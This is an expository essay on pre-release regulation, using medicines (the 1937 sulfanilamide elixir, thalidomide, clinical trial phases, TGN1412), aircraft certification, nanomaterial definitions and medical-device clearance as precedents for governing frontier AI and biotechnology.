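# How new technologies are reviewed before release: medicines, aircraft and nanomaterials, and what they imply for frontier AI and biotechnology

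## Why some technologies are reviewed before release

Firms can sell most new products without prior approval, and courts and regulators deal with any harm afterwards through lawsuits, recalls and fines. For a few technologies, governments require approval first. A company may not sell a new medicine until an agency has examined its evidence, and an airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an authority has certified the design. Pre-deployment norms are the rules, standards and codes that apply before sale or release, and they range from binding approval to voluntary codes of good practice. In 2026 governments are still deciding which of them should apply to engineered organisms and to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Much of the vocabulary in that debate comes from the regulation of medicines, and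 modern American medicines law dates from a raspberry-flavoured drug sold in 1937.

### The elixir and the 1938 law

Sulfanilamide treated streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely for some time as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history written for the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity before the company sent out 633 shipments. The mixture killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many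 of them children with sore throats.

Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the stock only because it was misbranded. The word "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution, and this one contained no alcohol. If the product had been labeled a "solution", the agency would have had no case. Nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists went out to trace the bottles. They and local officials recovered a little over 234 of the 240 gallons, and the rest caused the deaths.

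The danger would have been easy to find. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and Ballentine judges that a few simple animal experiments would have shown that the elixir was toxic. The firm's owner said that he and his chemists could not have foreseen the results, but they had not been required to check whether the elixir was safe.

A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stalled in Congress for five years. According to *Part II*, an FDA history of the new act, the outcry over the elixir got the bill passed and changed its drug provisions. President Roosevelt signed the bill in June 1938. From then on, the firm seeking approval (the applicant, or "sponsor" in drug law) had to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

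This moved the burden of proof away from the government, for which it had been heavy. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes the case of a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed, called Banbar, as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it. But it also had to prove that he meant to defraud his customers, and the jury found for the salesman.

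But the 1938 act let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did nothing within 60 days of its application.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States under the name Kevadon. Frances Kelsey, a recently hired FDA medical officer, reviewed the application. By then, Canada and 20 European and African countries had approved the drug, as Clarke notes in *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical, so she refused approval and pressed for more data. Under the 60-day rule, the drug would have been approved if she had not responded in time. Meanwhile, women abroad who had taken thalidomide for morning sickness gave birth to thousands of children with shortened or missing limbs. The company withdrew its application after the harm became clear, as Global Health NOW reports.

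The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports 17 American births of deformed infants tied to thalidomide, which the company had already distributed to 1,200 physicians without the agency's knowledge.

Congress responded in October 1962 with a law best known for requiring proof that a drug works, even though effectiveness was not the problem with thalidomide. The reason was mostly political. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on drug prices and extravagant advertising claims, and thalidomide gave the resulting bill the votes it needed. Both houses passed it unanimously.

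Other clauses addressed the thalidomide disaster more directly. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* let the government demand results from animal and other preclinical tests before a company supplied an unapproved drug to doctors for clinical testing. According to the U.S. Supreme Court (1973), drug applications had previously taken effect automatically unless the FDA issued an order against them, but under the amendments the FDA had to actively approve them. West Germany and Great Britain also reformed their drug laws after thalidomide, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*.

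### Aviation and nanotechnology

Advance review of medicines followed deaths, but in aviation the industry itself also pressed for regulation. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926 at the urging of industry leaders who, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's US regulator, believed the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action. There was also fear of accidents, and the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the first federal aviation regulator, describes widespread worry about chaos in skies full of unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots. People with money in air transport presumably wanted rules because passengers and mail contracts depended on confidence in the aircraft.

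The first regulations came out on 31 December 1926. On 29 March 1927 the government issued Aircraft Type Certificate No. 1 to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane. A type certificate is the authority's finding that an aircraft design meets the applicable safety requirements.

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, a scale at which, in the definition the European Environment Agency uses, unique phenomena make new applications possible. The debate over how to regulate it began without a nanotechnology disaster. *Framework for the Analysis of Nanotechnologies' Impacts and Ethical Acceptability* traces the ethical debate to the public revolt against genetically modified products, which nanotechnology's backers did not want to repeat. *The Evolution of Nanoparticle Regulation* (2026) contrasts nanoparticles with radiation, where controls followed catastrophes,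 while institutions took up nanoparticles earlier and could use existing regulatory systems.

Regulating nanomaterials was hard even with an early start. In November 2008 Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution asked for more testing and a research programme rather than a moratorium. Its chair, Sir John Lawton, said that innovation in the field ["far outstrips our capacity to respond to the risks", as Citeline's *UK Royal Commission on nano* reported]. Nobody could name the test that the law should require for nanomaterials as a class, whereas any chemist could have done so for medicines after the elixir.

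### The Collingridge dilemma

The general form of this problem is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar who set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow", as Collingridge is quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

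A technology's effects are hard to know early on because many appear only once large numbers of people use it and adjust their lives around it. By then it is hard to control, because firms have built factories, customers have formed habits, and both have an interest in carrying on. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem. On Genus and Stirling's reading, he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to fix, such as many small units rather than a few huge ones with long lead times and specialised infrastructure.

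Pre-deployment review forces someone to study a product's effects while the product is still easy to stop. It only helps with effects that tests can reveal before release, so its value depends largely on how many of the important effects are of that kind.

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that decades of experience since Collingridge show the dilemma to be real but less disabling than it sounds, because a new technology often does harm by a familiar mechanism. The elixir is a clear example, a new product containing a poison that the medical literature had already described. Parson counts civil aviation as a different kind of success. Serious failures there are rare and have tangled causes, which makes them hard to study, but strong control makes up for this limited knowledge. Designs are standardised, operators are competent, and no significant political force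 opposes strict safety.

His hard cases include technologies that nobody can define well, such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Each of these terms covers many activities with different risks, so a rule based on the term applies to harmless activities and misses dangerous ones. He also concedes that a few decades without a catastrophe may be too short a record to prove that anyone has managed the risk of a rare one well.

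### Four kinds of norm

There are four main kinds of pre-deployment norms. Under approval regulation, a regulator requires tests and may forbid the next step based on the results. Under certification against standards, a product must meet written requirements set in advance. Notification requires a firm to tell the authority before marketing a product, which it may then do unless the authority acts. A voluntary code is a published set of principles or practices that an organisation adopts without being legally required to.

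Two questions separate them better than the labels do: who has to produce the evidence, and what happens if nobody does anything?

| Norm | Who produces the evidence | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval regulation | The applicant, through tests the regulator requires | The product stays off the market | US medicines since 1962 |
| Certification against standards | The applicant, by showing that the product meets written requirements | The product stays uncertified and, where the law demands a certificate, out of use | Aircraft designs |
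| Notification | The applicant supplies a file; the authority must find grounds to object | The product goes on sale | US medicines from 1938 to 1962 came close |
| Voluntary code | Whoever adopts the code, as far as they choose | The product goes on sale | Nanotechnology codes of conduct |

A law can resemble approval on one scale and notification on the other, as the 1938 drug law did. It put the burden of evidence on the applicant, as approval does, but let the drug onto the market if the agency didn't act by the deadline, as notification does. The FDA's own histories describe the act as pre-market approval, which is fair for cases where a reviewer kept blocking a drug, as Kelsey did, but too generous for those where the agency missed the deadline.

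The line between approval and certification is also blurry. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, counts aircraft certification as a form of approval regulation, since in both cases the firm needs explicit approval based on tests of the product. In practice, the two differ in how much the parties can settle in advance. An aircraft maker can read most of the requirements before designing the aircraft, while a drug reviewer has to weigh benefits against harms that may be specific to one molecule.

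### Why approval joins testing to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the data to decide whether to allow that step. The power to require tests and the power to block the next step are each weaker without the other.

If a regulator can make a firm run tests and report the results but cannot block the launch, the firm has good reason to choose the cheapest test that satisfies the rule. Carpenter and Ezell's example is a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required reports of certain AI test results without tying them to any approval. Medicines offer some evidence of what happens after a regulator has given up its veto. The FDA can ask for further studies once a drug is on sale, but by then the company already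 has its approval. A study by Moore and Furberg, cited by Carpenter and Ezell, found that companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to do such studies five years after the drugs were approved in 2008. That share is low, though it probably overstates the neglect, because some of the other studies may have needed more than five years.

A regulator with a veto but no test results has little to base its decision on, and must either refuse or approve products blindly. Kelsey's case shows how testing and a veto reinforce each other. Merrell had a reason to answer her requests for data because she could keep its product off the market.

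The combination also changes how firms behave long before any decision. A regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Because a drug company earns most from its newest products, it will apply again and so benefits from a good reputation with the reviewers. Most of the system's cost therefore comes from the experiments, and only a small part from the agency's decision. Carpenter and Ezell draw these points largely from mathematical models of regulation, and they take no position on whether approval regulation is efficient, even for medicines.

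### False approval and false rejection

A regulator with a veto can make two mistakes. It can approve a harmful or useless product (a false approval), or it can reject or delay a good one (a false rejection). Both can kill people. A bad antibiotic can poison patients, and patients can die of untreated infections while a good antibiotic waits for review.

The public can see the deaths caused by releasing a harmful drug more easily than the deaths caused by delaying or rejecting a useful one. The elixir's victims had names, doctors and bottles with prescription labels. One mother wrote to President Roosevelt about her daughter Joan's death, and in Ballentine's account, an inspector in South Carolina found a victim's bottle on the grave. Nobody can identify the victims of a false rejection in this way. The people a delayed drug would have saved die of the disease they already had, and their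 families may never hear that the drug existed. Their number can only be estimated, using assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

Thalidomide shows that a regulator needs luck to get credit for a correct refusal. Kelsey's decision became famous because other countries had approved the drug and people could see the harm it did there. If every regulator had refused, no one would have known what they had prevented. The same refusal would have been a false rejection if the drug had been harmless, and few people outside the company would have noticed.

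This gives an agency that cares about its reputation a reason to lean towards caution regardless of the evidence. Other pressures work against that caution. Patients with a life-threatening disease who know of a promising drug and cannot get it are a visible group, and from 1987 federal rules let some of them have experimental drugs while companies were still collecting data. Complaints about slow review also eventually led Congress, in 1992, to make drug companies pay fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA committed to deadlines. Meadows reports that the fees allowed a 60 per cent increase in the staff reviewing new drugs, with a target of completing each review in ten months by 2002.

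## What counts as a new product, and what triggers review

A regulator can approve or refuse only the products that the law requires it to review. Kelsey could hold up Kevadon because thalidomide was clearly a new drug in the United States. Many products are harder to classify, such as a familiar pigment ground finer or an airliner design that has flown for decades and is now fitted with larger engines. Each regime therefore needs to define the regulated unit, meaning what a review covers, and how far that unit can change before it needs another review. If the definition wrongly excludes a product, even good tests don't help because they are never applied to it.

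Nanomaterials strain these definitions badly, because size sets them apart and chemicals law mostly sorts substances by composition.

### The chemical-identity problem

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) governs most industrial chemicals in the United States. Drugs, food, cosmetics and pesticides fall under other laws. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of chemicals already in commerce. A firm must send the agency a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes a chemical, unless that chemical is on the inventory.

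EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008) explained how the agency would treat nanoscale versions of listed chemicals. The act defines a chemical substance as one "of a particular molecular identity", which EPA takes to mean the atoms in a molecule, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. Anatase and brookite, two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, are therefore different chemicals, as are graphite and diamond. But EPA regards a particle as a collection of molecules, so a smaller particle of the same crystal is the same chemical. Carbon nanotubes could count as new because they have no larger counterpart, but a nanoscale form of a listed chemical could not, even though EPA accepted that its physical and chemical properties might differ.

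Under this position, a chemical's listing covered all its forms, so nanoscale versions needed no premanufacture notice. If a firm notified EPA of a new chemical in coarse form and started making it, the chemical went on the inventory, and a nanoscale version could follow without another notice. EPA might then have reviewed only the coarse form, even though customers were buying the nanoscale one.

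The exemption was probably large. The European Commission expected most nanomaterials to be nanoscale forms of "phase-in" substances, roughly those already on the European market before the current chemicals law, according to the preamble to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018). If the American market is similar, EPA's reading exempted most nanomaterials.

Still, EPA had a respectable legal case. Congress had written the definition, and the agency had always ignored particle size in applying it. EPA also said that a chemical's form could still matter when it assessed risk. A different reading would have raised difficult questions about ordinary powders, which firms had long sold in many grades.

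### What EPA could still do

EPA could restrict nanomaterials that did count as new. Its *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* reports more than 160 new-chemical notices for nanoscale materials since 2005. In response, EPA limited how the materials could be used and released to the environment, and required protective equipment and testing. It imposed many of these conditions through consent orders, which bind the firm that filed the notice, and through significant new use rules, which can extend similar conditions to other firms. Under such a rule, anyone who wants to use a chemical in a way the rule designates as new must notify EPA first.

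EPA can also apply a use rule to a listed chemical, so it could bring a nanoscale form of an old chemical into review by designating the manufacture of that form as a significant new use. But the agency has to write and defend the rule before the firm has any obligation.

Congress strengthened the review of new chemicals in June 2016. Until then, a firm could start manufacturing a new chemical once the review period ended unless EPA acted, much as drug companies could under the 1938 law. EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical before manufacture starts. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the firm may proceed. Otherwise, EPA must impose restrictions, require more information, or both. Congress made a similar change for medicines in 1962.

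The amendments did not change the molecular definition, so a nanoscale form of a listed chemical still did not need the new finding. If anything, a firm now had more to gain from having its product classed as existing rather than new.

EPA covered those existing chemicals in a reporting rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), which took effect that August. Firms must report what they make, how much, by what process, who may be exposed, and any health and environmental data they hold. The rule covers a material only if its small size gives it a different property and that property is a reason for making it. One of EPA's examples is gold, which can look red or purple at the nanoscale. Companies with annual sales below $11 million are exempt.

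Under EPA's rule, a firm should file its report 135 days before it starts making a new nanoscale form. Several companies objected that this amounted to new-chemical review. EPA replied that the 135 days were not a waiting period and that a firm could start earlier. A firm reports what it knows or can reasonably find out, and does not have to run any tests. The rule therefore lacks both the required tests and the veto of approval regulation. It is even a little weaker than ordinary notification, because the authority has no guaranteed period in which to object. EPA presented the rule only as information-gathering, and expected industry to spend about 360,000 hours on it in the first year.

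EPA also had to decide when one nanoscale form of a chemical became a different one. Its main test requires a deliberate change in the manufacturing process, a shift in average particle size of more than seven standard deviations, and an equally large shift in one of four other properties, such as surface area. The agency wanted to avoid requiring a new report for every slightly different batch. A new shape or coating also counts as a separate form.

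### Counting particles or weighing them

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) defined nanomaterials by size, as materials in which at least half the particles, by number, have an external dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres (nm). The definition is meant to select materials for closer scrutiny, not to indicate whether they are dangerous.

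Whether a rule measures nanoscale content by number or by weight can decide whether it covers a material. Suppose a powder contains equal numbers of spheres 50 nm and 1,000 nm across, all of one material. Each large sphere is 20 times as wide as a small one, so it has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times the volume and mass. The small spheres therefore make up only about 0.0125% of the powder's mass. The European definition covers this powder because half its particles are nanoscale. The American reporting rule does not, because it leaves out materials with less than 1% of nanoscale particles by weight. The powder would need about 81 small spheres for every large one to reach 1%, and nearly 99% of its particles would then be nanoscale.

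The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) compares thresholds from several countries and organisations. Applied to the example powder, they give different answers:

| Definition | Nanoscale share required | Example powder |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 50% by number | Covered |
| Australian working definition | 10% by number | Covered |
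| Swiss guideline for safety data sheets | 1% by number | Covered |
| European trade unions' proposal | 80% by number, with a mixed category from 10% | Mixed category |
| US reporting rule | 1% by weight | Not covered |
| Chemical industry associations' proposals | 10% by weight | Not covered |

EPA agreed with a commenter that a few very large particles can skew a measurement by weight. It chose weight anyway because firms already used that method most widely and because 1% matched a cut-off in workplace safety rules. Convenience of this kind has also helped to make computing power a threshold in laws on AI models. The European Commission rejected weight because a few large particles could have taken a material out of the definition. It noted that a single particle 1 millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of 100 nm.

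The European figure of 50% has no firm scientific basis either; it is simply the point at which nanoscale particles become the majority. The European Commission's scientific advisers had proposed a statistical approach with a threshold of 0.15%. The Commission set the figure far higher because so many materials would otherwise have qualified, but it acknowledged that even a small share of nanoscale particles might sometimes justify an assessment.

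The two systems also treat clumps differently. If 50 nm particles fuse into lumps 500 nm across, the European definition uses the size of the particles inside the lumps, where they can be identified, while the American rule uses the size of the lumps. The same powder can therefore count as nano in Europe but not in the United States.

The European Commission revised its definition in 2022. It kept the 50% threshold, restricted the definition to solid particles, and removed an option to use a lower threshold in particular laws. Environmental and other non-governmental groups objected most strongly to that last change. The Commission answered that regulators could still act on materials below the threshold, and gave the example of food, where official guidance already includes questions for applicants about small fractions of nanoparticles. ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and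 occupational safety, objected to the restriction to solid particles. It warned that regulators would overlook tiny capsules, such as liposomes, that carry active substances in medicine, food and farming.

The new definition also excludes any material with less than 6 square metres of particle surface per cubic centimetre, which spares firms some expensive particle counting. The example powder has about 6.01, so the definition still narrowly covers it. If its large spheres were 1,100 nm across, the figure would be about 5.5 and the powder would be excluded, even though half its particles would still be nanoscale. The Commission based the cut-off on measurements of many commercial materials, and such two-size mixtures are presumably rare among them. A cut-off that works for these ordinary products can still fail if someone designs a material to fall below it.

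### European data duties

The main European law that attaches duties to the definition of a nanomaterial is REACH, under which firms must register the chemicals they make or import. Since 1 January 2020, firms handling at least one tonne a year of a substance in nanoscale form (a "nanoform") have had to supply data on that form, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Nanomaterials*. A firm cannot apply one nanoform's test results to another just because their molecules are alike. The European Commission's position on this point was almost the opposite of the one EPA took in 2008.

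A nanoparticle's shape and surface can affect its toxicity, and a test designed for dissolved chemicals may give a misleading result. One standard test looks for mutations in bacteria, but some nanoparticles cannot get through the bacterial cell wall, so the test may miss an effect. In such cases, the 2018 regulation calls for tests on mammalian cells or other recognised methods. It also generally requires the basic toxicity test to use inhalation rather than swallowing, because people are more likely to breathe these materials in.

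Compliance started badly. By February 2020, less than two months after the deadline, the European Chemicals Agency had received nanoform data for only 36 substances, against roughly 300 expected, according to the National Law Review's *ECHA Urges Companies to Provide More Data on Nanoforms* (2020). That early count reflects preparation more than the law's lasting effect. More troublingly, the authorities concluded in the German Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025) that many registrations still lacked the required data after five years. The European system's slogan is "no data, no market", but these materials had evidently stayed on the market with incomplete files.

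Under a separate rule for cosmetics, a firm must notify the Commission six months before selling a product that contains a nanomaterial. If the Commission doubts that the product is safe, it can ask a scientific committee for an opinion and then ban or restrict the ingredient. The rules are stricter for colourants, preservatives and ultraviolet filters, because firms may use only those on an approved list.

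The cosmetics law also has its own definition, which covers only intentionally produced materials that are insoluble or persist in the body, and sets no percentage. Food law has another, and the European Parliament declined to approve a change that would have aligned it with the Commission's, according to the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026). Even REACH was still using the Commission's 2011 definition in June 2025, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025). The same powder can therefore count as a nanomaterial in paint but as an ordinary ingredient in food in the European Union.

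### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

Nanomaterials were not reviewed because the law treated a changed product as identical to an old one. Other laws offer a shorter review for changed products. The best-known example is the 510(k) route for medical devices in the United States, named after a section of the drug and device law.

Congress created the modern system for devices in 1976. A high-risk device normally needs full approval, which requires evidence that it is safe and effective. Under 510(k), the maker instead shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ if the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness and data show that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Most 510(k) applications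 include no clinical trial. The US Supreme Court noted in 1996 that the FDA spent an average of about 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a full approval.

The weakness of this process is that the predicate may itself have reached the market through a 510(k) comparison, as may the device before it, in a chain going back to products on sale before 1976 that no federal reviewer had approved. Each step can be small and reasonable, yet the last device can differ greatly from the first. Equivalence is also weak evidence of safety if nobody has established that the predicate was safe.

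In 2005 the FDA cleared a metal-on-metal hip, DePuy's ASR XL, through 510(k) without a clinical trial of the device. Most artificial hips have a metal or ceramic ball moving against a plastic lining, which wears out. The ASR XL had a metal ball in a metal cup, an older design that makers had revived in the hope that it would last longer in active patients. In some patients the metal surfaces shed cobalt and chromium into the surrounding tissue, damaging it. British registry data indicated that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide.

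A trial might have missed some of this harm, since much of it took years to appear. But full approval would at least have required the maker to study the hip in patients before general sale. In 2016 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to apply for full approval if they wanted to keep selling them.

### Changed aircraft

Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale, because manufacturers keep aircraft families in production for decades. For a long time, they could usually certify a new version against the safety requirements that had applied to the original. The FAA tightened this practice in 2000 with the changed-product rule.

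Under the rule, a changed aircraft must in principle meet the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. The manufacturer can keep to older requirements if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part of the aircraft in question, or if meeting the newer requirements would add little to safety or be impractical. A change is significant if, for example, it alters the aircraft's general configuration or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certificate. If the redesign is so extensive that the authority would have to examine nearly everything again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

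This rule is better than substantial equivalence in one respect, because the FAA has to consider a change together with earlier relevant changes to the same design. A long series of small changes should therefore eventually count as a large one. But the exceptions leave plenty of room for judgement, and Boeing was able to get the 737 MAX certified in 2017 as a variant under a type certificate from 1967.

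### The case against reviewing every variant

Many changes make products safer, and requiring a full review of every changed product, though simple, could delay or prevent them. If a manufacturer had to recertify a whole aircraft to improve one warning system, it might leave the old system in place. A firm that found a weak joint in its implant could face years of trials before it could sell a stronger version, while patients continued to receive the weak one. These false rejections are especially frustrating because the inferior product is already on the market.

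Pigment makers apply a similar argument to nanomaterials. Eurocolour and VdMi (2025), two industry associations, point out that many pigments have been on sale for decades or centuries and were classed as nanomaterials only when the European Union adopted a definition. Each pigment exists in many commercial grades with slightly different properties. Reviewing every grade separately would mean repeating animal studies on each one, which the associations believe would add negligible knowledge. They have an obvious interest in avoiding the cost, and long use does not prove that a dust is harmless to the workers who breathe it. But they are surely right that testing a new grade of an old pigment often reveals very little new about its toxicity.

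The objection is a good reason not to require full review of small changes, but a much weaker reason to clear a product because it resembles another. An easy route for variants also discourages innovation, since it rewards a firm for staying close to an old design when a new one might be safer.

A more promising approach is to let a firm reuse old evidence if it can show that the change does not affect the risk. REACH already attempts this by letting a firm group similar nanoforms into a set and assess them together. The firm must define the limits of the set and justify its claim that variation within them does not affect the assessment of hazard, exposure or risk. But the German Federal Environment Ministry reports that firms and authorities still have unresolved problems with grouping, and that there are too few standard test methods suited to nanomaterials. Eurocolour and VdMi also want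 to redesign the system, though they deny that their files have gaps and oppose any new data requirements.

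## Testing in stages: how clinical trials work

The developer of an entirely new medicine cannot reuse evidence from an earlier product, so it tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands. Stage gates separate these steps, and a product may pass each one only if the evidence so far meets a stated condition. The number of people at risk should grow only as uncertainty about the drug falls. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) describes drug development as an attempt to reduce this uncertainty "step-by-step".

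### Before the first human dose

Researchers first look for a molecule that acts on a target in the body, usually a protein involved in a disease. They then give it to animals, typically a rodent and a larger species, to learn which organs it damages and at what dose. The highest dose at which the animals show no harm matters a good deal later.

In the United States, the company then files an investigational new drug application. Federal regulations (eCFR) require this to include the animal results, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the human trials. The company must also commit to having an ethics committee review each study. The trial may begin after 30 days if the FDA does not object.

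So for most drugs, human testing can begin if the FDA does not object. Congress abolished this kind of default for the sale of medicines in 1962. Some research, such as studies of emergency patients who cannot consent, needs the FDA's written permission.

The FDA can stop a trial at any time by ordering a clinical hold, by telephone if necessary. Researchers cannot then recruit anyone new, and people already taking the drug normally have to stop. In phase 1, the FDA can order a hold if the risk to volunteers is unreasonable, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. The trial cannot resume until the FDA allows it.

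### The three phases

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people. Many are healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are often tested in patients instead. Researchers raise the dose gradually, measure how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, and record side effects. They want to find doses that people can tolerate and that might work, and the programme ends if there are none.

Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether a drug works. Up to several hundred patients with the disease take it, usually alongside a control group that does not. From phase 2 on, the FDA can also stop a trial whose design is clearly inadequate for its purpose, because such a trial exposes patients to risk and produces little useful information. If convincing evidence shows that the drug is ineffective, the agency can move to terminate the whole investigation.

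Phase 3 trials include several hundred to several thousand patients. They are meant to show whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and to supply the information doctors will read on its label.

A company does not need the FDA's approval to move a drug from one phase to the next. One application can cover several phases, and the phases can overlap. The FDA offers companies a meeting at the end of phase 2, but its comments are only advice unless it also orders a hold. In practice, the company makes most decisions about whether to continue. It can abandon a drug at any time, and it has good reason to abandon a weak one before paying for phase 3.

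The final checkpoint is much stricter. The company submits what Carpenter and Ezell describe as a massive dossier, with its trial results and manufacturing data. It cannot sell the drug until the FDA decides that the drug is safe enough and effective.

### TGN1412

Phase 1 involves the fewest people because researchers know least at that stage about how the drug will affect them. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy young men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at a private research unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. TeGenero's drug was an antibody that directly stimulates T cells, a central part of the immune system. Six men received the drug and two received salt water.

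*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in which staff started the infusions ten minutes apart, so the last man received his just over an hour after the first. Severe headaches and muscle pain began about an hour after each dose of the drug. Within 16 hours, all six men given the drug were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, two of them after prolonged intensive care.

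A ten-minute gap between doses was too short to reveal a reaction, because the first headache began 50 minutes after the infusion, by which time staff could have started several more. All six men had reacted within 90 minutes, so a two-hour wait after the first active dose would probably have spared the other five. The plan for blood tests was also inadequate, because the samples went to a laboratory elsewhere and the doctors did not have the results during the emergency.

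The trial had passed its reviews. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), neither the British regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee queried the interval between doses. An expert's letter to the committee did discuss a cytokine storm, the runaway immune reaction that the men went on to suffer, but rated the risk as low. Even a low risk was a reason to see what happened to the first man before dosing the next. The information sheet told volunteers that dosing would be staggered "for practical reasons".

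### Choosing the first dose

The dose was one 500th of the dose that had caused no observed harm in monkeys, according to slides on the official inquiry available from PMDA, Japan's drug regulator. This safety margin offered little protection if monkeys and people responded differently. A later review, *TGN1412*, lists two missed warnings: the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, the immune system's signalling chemicals, and the developers had done too few tests on human cells.

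The alternative is to estimate the lowest dose at which the drug would have any effect in a person. Sims works through this method for TGN1412. The dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram comes to 7 milligrams for a 70-kilogram man. Dissolving 7 milligrams in 2.5 litres of blood plasma gives a concentration of about 18.7 nanomolar, a measure of the number of molecules per litre.

In the simplest model of binding, the share of targets that a drug occupies is C / (C + K), where C is its concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. For TGN1412, K was about 1.9 nanomolar. The first dose, though considered tiny, produced a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar, enough to occupy 18.7 / (18.7 + 1.9), or roughly 91%, of the drug's targets. Occupying only 10% would have required a concentration of K / 9, or about 0.2 nanomolar, and therefore a dose about 90 times lower.

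Pharmacologists call the dose at which effects should just begin the minimal anticipated biological effect level. Under the European guideline, companies should now estimate both this level and the no-harm dose in animals. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug is expected to be active, with a further safety margin that depends on how new the drug is and how relevant the animal tests are.

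### Staggered dosing and stopping rules

CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports a British expert group's interim advice that researchers in trials of this type should first dose only one person, then wait long enough for any reaction to develop.

Under the European guideline, one person in each group of volunteers normally receives the drug first, perhaps alongside a second person receiving a placebo, although a company can argue for an exception. Staff watch them for a period set in advance and review the data before dosing the rest of the group. Researchers must review each group's data before giving anyone a higher dose. The trial plan must limit how far the dose can rise at each step and include rules for stopping. In healthy volunteers, dosing stops after one serious reaction that the drug might have caused, or after two severe but less dangerous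 ones in the same group.

The 2017 version of the guideline followed another disaster, a French trial of a pain drug from the Portuguese company Bial in which one healthy volunteer died and five more were seriously injured (Van Bael & Bellis, *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation*, 2017). The men had taken the drug daily for several days before anyone fell ill, so care over the first dose would not have protected them. The clinic gave the others their next dose the morning after the first man went into hospital. Companies are now supposed to tell investigators and participants about a severe reaction before anyone takes another dose.

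Staggering doses between volunteers works best for harms that appear quickly and affect many people. If a drug injures everyone who takes it, the first volunteer's reaction will show this, but if it injures one person in ten, there is a 90% chance that the first volunteer will be fine.

### Data monitoring boards

In large trials, someone needs to check the results as they come in, but patients and their doctors are not supposed to know who is taking the drug, and the company has a lot of money at stake. Companies therefore often appoint an independent data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians who can see the results for each treatment group during the trial.

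The board can recommend stopping the trial because the drug is doing harm, because it works so well that withholding it from the control group would be wrong, or because the trial has no realistic chance of success. Formally the board only advises, but a company that continued against that advice would have to justify its decision to regulators and ethics committees, and to a court if patients died.

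In December 2006 the board overseeing a trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug made by Pfizer, found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in a comparison group of about the same size. Pfizer stopped development at once. The drug raised "good" cholesterol as intended, and smaller trials had given the company enough confidence to enrol 15,000 patients in this one. The higher death rate among patients taking the drug only became clear in a trial of that size.

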